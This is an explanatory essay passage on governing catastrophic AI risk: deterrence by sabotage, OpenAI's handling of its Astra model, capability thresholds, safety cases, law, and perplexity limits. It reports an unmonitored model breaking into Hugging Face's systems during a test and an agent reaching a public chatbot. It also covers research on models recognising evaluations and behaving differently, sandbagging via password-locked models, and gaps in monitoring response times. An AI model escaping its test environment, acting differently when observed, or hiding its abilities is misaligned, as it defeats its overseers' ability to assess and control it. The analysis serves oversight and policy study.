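The critics mostly object that the remedy could itself be a catastrophe. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* warns that a world government could become totalitarian, and that people couldn't escape a bad one by moving elsewhere. The online essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* criticises Bostrom for offering a one-size-fits-all remedy. A reader replied that this is unfair, because Bostrom himself discusses the dangers of surveillance and makes the strength of his case depend on how likely the world is to be vulnerable.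 Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed. But he thinks people often exaggerate threats to humanity's survival, and that many past problems that seemed intolerable were better than the drastic remedies.

The pandemic forecasts suggest that watching everyone could add little protection against epidemics of that kind, because the median expert expected safeguards on AI models and DNA sales to remove most of the risk that AI adds. Righetti's figures also imply only about one attempt every twenty years by someone able to engineer a virus, even with AI, rather than thousands. Bostrom's case for watching everyone is stronger for a weapon that needed no laboratory and could kill billions, because even one attempt every twenty years would be too many.

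A rival's progress in automated research could also provoke a war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no major power would let another gain complete dominance through AI. They expect governments to spy on a rival's project, then secretly sabotage its training runs, and if necessary attack its data centres with cyberweapons or missiles. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modelled on nuclear deterrence, and hope that the threat of sabotage will discourage a race. To limit escalation, they recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would respond and that companies build data centres away from cities.

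Deterrence of this kind depends on governments knowing when a rival is close to a decisive lead. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they may be unable to tell. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't detect better software running on the same chips. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and could still only estimate that the company's progress had accelerated by between 1.5 and 2.8 times, and a foreign government would usually have less information.

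A government might nevertheless attack on weak evidence. Let p be the chance that the rival's project leads to domination, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of attacking, including the risk of war. If an attack would certainly stop the project, it appears worthwhile when

p × L > C.

If a government thought domination would be ten times as bad as the consequences of an attack, it would attack once it put the probability that a project would lead to domination above 10%. At 10%, nine projects in ten would never have led to domination. If a company announced that it had crossed a self-improvement threshold, a foreign government might raise its estimate of that probability, even if the company meant only that progress had doubled.

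### Speed, reversibility, actors and warning signs

| | Weapons help | Self-improvement | State control |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast harm could spread | Weeks to months after a pathogen begins to spread | Months to years after research speeds up | Days for a coup, years for gradual repression |
| Whether people could reverse it | They could contain an outbreak and rebuild, unless almost everyone died | They could while they still controlled the systems, or while rivals could catch up | They could at first, but less easily as the regime removed opponents |
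| Who would have to act | One person or a small team | One leading developer or government | A government and its security forces, or a few plotters with obedient AI |
| What outsiders might notice | Suspicious orders or unusual cases of illness | Faster releases, although the best evidence is inside companies | New laws, purchases and arrests, but probably not a hidden loyalty or a coup plot |

A weapons attack needs the fewest people, so safeguards have to work against every user. Inspectors couldn't watch everyone who uses a chatbot, but they could in principle watch the few companies that lead AI research. They would need permission to enter, though, and a government building its own decisive lead or a system to control its population would have good reason to refuse.

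## Do thresholds give warning in time, and what happens when one is crossed?

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards. The company stopped some of the work, continued the rest, and began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement.

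### Astra and the duty to halt

A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattack if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI fears that one person with such a model could break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI itself.

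OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that the company had reached its conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and advice from experts. OpenAI tightened security and paused any Astra work that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, though the framework uses the word "halt".

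| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and continued some Astra training |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra |
| Later in September | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |

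OpenAI described the restart and the designation in *Path to Astra*, published in September. Most customers can use only a version of Astra that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, while a small group of testers gets the full ability.

The wording gives OpenAI two defences. "Cannot rule out" is weaker than "has reached", so the duty to halt may not have applied before 1 September. The duty also lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which is easier than building them. By 18 August the company had defined stricter security requirements and started to put them in place, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

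These defences are weak if the purpose of the duty is to prevent harm during development. A company that keeps training until it is certain a model has crossed the threshold may find out only after the dangerous part of the training is over. OpenAI has treated other models as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out, and some Astra training went on while the company was still working out the requirements. It strengthened its safeguards during development, as the framework also requires, but it didn't halt development in the ordinary sense.

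A complete halt might have been a mistake, though, because it could have stopped the tests OpenAI needed to find out how dangerous Astra was and the training meant to make the model behave better. OpenAI sensibly moved safety and alignment work into its more secure systems first. The framework would have been more useful if it had specified which work must stop and which may continue.

### The warning that didn't come

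In July, another unreleased OpenAI model did more harm than Astra when it broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI hadn't yet designated any model as Critical. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring this model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's cyber thresholds gave four weeks' notice of Astra's release but didn't prevent the break-in.

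OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for much of its most advanced work. Detectors that need little computing power examine every token the model produces and pass suspicious activity to more powerful systems. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to confirm that the alert is false, and if they can't, they should pause the work. A model could therefore act for up to an hour before being paused, even if everyone met their targets. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

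The pause later in September was closer to a halt than anything OpenAI did in August, and it followed more incidents. In one, according to InfoCom, an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. So far, incidents have led OpenAI to act more strictly than the crossing of a threshold did.

On 18 August OpenAI also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes as a rewrite of the company's main security document. OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version in late October, and neither of its two policy proposals in November mentions a replacement. In that version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical before OpenAI had done so.

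### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds a list of safety goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

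Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests couldn't clearly establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they hadn't persuaded anyone else to act. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Finally, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards by itself. On this point, Anthropic cites a RAND report, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

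Behind these reasons is a collective action argument. If a careful developer pauses and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to study the strongest models. Let c be the chance per year that the careful developer's models cause a catastrophe, and r the chance that everyone else's do. While both are small, the total risk is about c + r. A pause removes c but may increase r by some amount d, so it makes the world more dangerous only if

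d > c.

If c is 1% and r is 3% (both invented figures), a pause cuts the total from 4% to 3% as long as the rivals' risk stays the same. It raises the total only if the rivals' risk grows by more than one percentage point. But a promise to pause applies only when the company's own safeguards are inadequate. c is then unusually high, so the rivals' risk would have to grow by more to outweigh the benefit of pausing. The argument against pausing is therefore weakest when the promise applies. It could still be right, since rivals with no careful competitor might become much more reckless, but nobody has measured either risk.

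Critics also doubt that a safety-minded company has to stay in front. Amodei accepts that a company can, to some extent, set a good example even when it is behind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's strategy encourages other companies to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety, which does more harm than good if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* in February that he understood the change but feared that danger could now rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

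OpenAI's rule about competitors lets the company relax its safeguards only as long as they stay better than the rival's. This limits how far its safeguards can fall, but the least careful company roughly sets that limit. Anthropic's rule instead depends on who is ahead. If two companies with such a rule are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause, even though both are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close.

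Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had also previously ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Dropping that rule loosened the policy less than it might seem, because the old rating took safeguards into account, so a model with dangerous abilities could still have counted as medium.

Both companies have since slowed down without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI says its September pause really hurt its competitive position. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. These delays are evidence that a leading company can withstand a short pause on its own, though it might not withstand one that lasts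 a year.

### Can the tests be trusted?

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. All of them have a stake in the company's success. OpenAI did announce its worry about Astra within a day, though it could have kept testing quietly. But the unmonitored model in July shows that a company can misjudge its own models without being dishonest. Outside evaluators would help with both conflicts of interest and honest mistakes, provided they can publish what they find.

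Tests also stop being informative as models improve. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most quick tests but might still be unable to help much with a weapon. Suppose that 99% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones would pass such a test, and that testers initially think a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A fail would lower that chance to about 1%, but a pass would raise it only to 24%. An easy test can therefore show that a weak model is probably harmless, but it provides little evidence about a strong one, and eventually every new model passes.

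Anthropic responded by adding stronger safeguards whenever it couldn't rule out the danger. This protects the public but gives the company little evidence to convince governments. Slower studies would be more convincing, but developers have usually released stronger models by the time the results are ready.

A model might also recognise a test and behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Those models are now old, and Pachocki expects newer ones to recognise tests more often. If a model misbehaved in 5% of the tasks it took to be real, but recognised 90% of tests and behaved well in those, testers would see misbehaviour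 in only 0.5% of tests.

This matters less for tests of ability, because testers can train a model to perform as well as it can. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built models that showed an ability only when given a password. Training on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough to bring out the ability without the password. But nobody could write such demonstrations for a superhuman ability. If OpenAI suspects that a model is underperforming, it must find a way around this or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

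Companies can change the thresholds as well as the tests. OpenAI announced its rewrite 11 days after it warned about Astra. Anthropic replaced its policy two weeks after it admitted that ruling out its research threshold was getting harder. Outsiders also struggle to keep track of changes, and thezvi warned that OpenAI's own list of changes in 2025 was incomplete. Some revisions correct real mistakes, and a company that never revised a policy from 2023 would be testing for the wrong things. To help show which revisions are corrections, companies could judge each new model by both the old and new wording for a year after any change.

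Painter's worry about gradual danger applies to all thresholds, because a model doesn't suddenly become dangerous at the point a company chooses. A threshold can still be useful because it settles in advance when people must act, but it has to leave them enough time. Suppose a company needs three months to test a model and build safeguards. The best models gained about 14 points a year on Epoch's index, or 3.5 points in three months. METR estimates that Anthropic is now progressing 1.9 times as fast as before. At that pace, a similar index would rise by 6.7 points in three months, and the company would have to set its threshold almost twice as far below the dangerous level to get the same warning.

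### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' policies with standard practice in industries where failures can kill people. It used 65 criteria based on that practice, covering four tasks: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and making sure someone is responsible. The companies scored between 8% and 35%.

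A company that combined the best existing practice on each criterion would still score only 52%. Even the most careful companies had large gaps, and most of them had the same ones. They generally didn't set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, say which capabilities would make them pause development, or explain how they would look for unforeseen dangers.

The low scores partly reflect how new the field is. AI companies lack the accident data that aviation has, so a company that invented a number might get a better score without being any safer. The study also rates what companies have written rather than what they do. OpenAI's duty to halt is the sort of commitment the researchers found missing elsewhere, yet it didn't stop work on Astra. The study came out in December 2025, before Anthropic gave up its promise to pause.

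### Limits on risk and arguments for safety

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) discuss an alternative, the risk threshold, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A developer or regulator would first decide how much risk is too much, for example by limiting how far an AI system may increase the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. This is more principled than a capability threshold because it starts from the harm to be avoided. But risk estimates are unreliable, so the researchers recommend using them mainly to choose capability thresholds, then basing most decisions on those thresholds.

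The formula from the first section can illustrate how. If N people attempt an attack each year and a share s get past the safeguards, a limit of L extra attacks a year means that the model may raise each person's chance of success by at most

L ÷ (N × s).

If there are 20 attempts a year, safeguards stop 19 users in 20, and the acceptable risk is one extra attack a century, the model may raise an attempt's chance of success by at most 0.01 ÷ (20 × 0.05), or one percentage point. Without safeguards, the limit would be 0.05 percentage points. With 200 attempts a year, both limits would be a tenth as large. A company has to state its assumptions to do this calculation, so others can dispute them. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the best claim to set the acceptable risk, because the public bears it.

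Another option is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and oil platforms. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues describe four arguments an AI developer could make: the system cannot cause a catastrophe, other controls would stop it, it can be trusted not to try, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

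A threshold usually lets a developer continue until a test gives it a reason to stop. A safety case reverses this burden of proof, so the developer may continue only once it has good reason to believe the system is safe. The difference is greatest in Anthropic's zone of ambiguity, where the evidence is inconclusive and a developer could proceed under a threshold but would have to stop under a safety case.

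But a safety case can be persuasive even when the system is unsafe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, although its safety case had recently been completed. An official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because they assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI company eager to release a model could make the same mistake, so someone independent has to look for flaws in its argument.

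### What the law requires

Companies can face legal penalties for ignoring their own safety policies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish and to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for these companies. The law doesn't set capability thresholds or let officials block a model. The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and can order them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

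A vague policy is hard to enforce, even in court. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing a model rated High for cyberattack without the protections its framework called for against misbehaving models. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it needed the protections only if the model could also act alone for long periods.

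OpenAI explains in a separate document for regulators that its Preparedness Framework, which contains the duty to halt, also covers practices that go beyond legal requirements. A regulator might therefore find the duty hard to enforce, depending on which document a court counts as the framework the law requires.

### Limits based on text prediction

Developers often discover what a model can do only after they have built it, which is late if the danger begins during development. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a measure of general ability and commit not to exceed a certain level until they can better understand and monitor their models. He favours perplexity, a measure that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token in a text.

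OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −ln p over a large text, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A score of L therefore corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−L), which the third column gives. This assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
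|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Developers can often predict perplexity from smaller training runs, so a limit on it could apply before they build the model. But Pachocki admits that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what will appear at 0.70. A limit there would be a precaution against surprises in general, not against a particular weapon or kind of cyberattack.

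Perplexity can badly understate progress because it misses the effect of step-by-step reasoning. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have registered almost no progress while OpenAI introduced its reasoning models.

Scores also depend on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose a model scores 0.80 on a text of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 800. If another company's model predicts the same text equally well but divides it into 900 tokens, it scores 800 ÷ 900, or 0.89, which is close to GPT-4's score. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable, and Google DeepMind researchers pointed out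 that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Developers could make their results comparable by measuring the total for an agreed text, but each would have to keep that text out of its training data.

There is also a lowest possible score, because some text is unpredictable, but nobody knows what that score is. If it is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the remaining error. If it is 0.3, the same step removes only 15%. The same drop in perplexity could therefore add more danger as models get closer to the minimum. Even so, a METR employee quoted by thezvi considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

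On 30 November, Altman and Brockman turned Pachocki's idea into two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how far AI surpasses people, and that these limits can change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that companies should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they go past each threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor the model, because monitoring has become harder as models have improved. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company called on other leading developers to join it in promising never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control.

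OpenAI's proposal combines a capability threshold with a safety case, and monitoring is a good place to start because several other safeguards depend on it. But OpenAI hasn't proposed a number for the first limit, a date, or a test of whether monitoring is good enough, or said who would enforce the limits. Until developers agree on those things, a company can support the principles without changing anything it does.

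### Amodei's proposals for Congress

A few hours earlier that day, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) had proposed laws instead of an agreement between companies. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In June, he had asked for compulsory tests of four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

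The November proposal has five parts:

- Developers would assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test models, and could prevent the release of unsafe ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with the same access as employees.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to help build its successors.
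- The law could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits and its safeguards hadn't improved to match.

The last part would restore something like the promise Anthropic gave up in February, but apply it to everyone. That answers the collective action argument, at least within the United States. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that states could pass stricter laws, and that companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules. Amodei wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to keep Chinese developers from catching up in the meantime.

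The newest idea is the waiting period, which Amodei compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor (quoted in Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). The generation of progress that OpenAI uses as an example took about 140 days in 2024 and would take 28 days at five times that pace. If no work on the next generation could start until the wait was over, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 118 days, only 1.2 times as fast as in 2024.

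| Pace without a wait (2024 = 1) | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The real effect would be smaller, because a company could continue its research with people and older models while it waited. But in the table, the rule slows a fast loop much more than a slow one. Nobody would have to measure the pace of progress, which has proved difficult for Anthropic's own threshold, but regulators would have to decide what counts as a new model and what counts as helping to build another. Otherwise, a company that updated one model every week might avoid the wait altogether.

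Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait first. METR's review of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks (77 days), so METR would not have finished within 60 days, and evaluators would have to hurry even with 90.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. A ban would also need a threshold, because someone would have to decide which systems are too powerful and how to identify them before a company builds one.

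Congress has passed little on AI so far, and President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects more activity from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, though the White House might still oppose any bill.

### Which alternatives could cover state control?

Most of these proposals concern dangers from AI companies and their customers, and do little about a government that misuses AI itself.

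| Alternative | A government watching its population | A small group seizing power |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Only if regulators count lost freedom as a harm | The same, with very uncertain estimates |
| Safety cases | If suppliers had to make the case for each government use | Yes, if the case had to exclude hidden loyalties |
| EU bans on certain uses | Partly, with an exemption for national security | No |
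| Limits on text prediction | No, because existing models can already read messages | Partly, by limiting how far ahead one group can get |
| Evaluators inside companies | Hardly | Partly, if the plotters work at the company |
| Approval by a legislature | Yes | Yes, for systems that the government uses |

Evaluators with the same access as employees could look for hidden loyalties and notice if a few executives kept the strongest model to themselves. They could do little about a security ministry that runs its own model. Government testing could make matters worse if the president controlled the testers, because officials might threaten to block a model unless its developer removed limits on surveillance. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this concern plausible. An independent agency and the right to appeal to a court would reduce the danger.

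The last row comes from LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, which proposes that Congress approve major uses of AI by the American government, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. Congress would then at least have a say in which AI systems replaced soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Before a system went into use, Congress could ask whether it would follow an unlawful order and who could change the system.

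Congress cannot vote on a system it doesn't know about, and governments keep many surveillance and weapons programmes secret. A majority loyal to the president might approve anything. Developers can also change a model's behaviour after the vote with a software update, so legislators would need the power to inspect systems in use and withdraw their approval. The proposal offers no protection in a country without an independent legislature.
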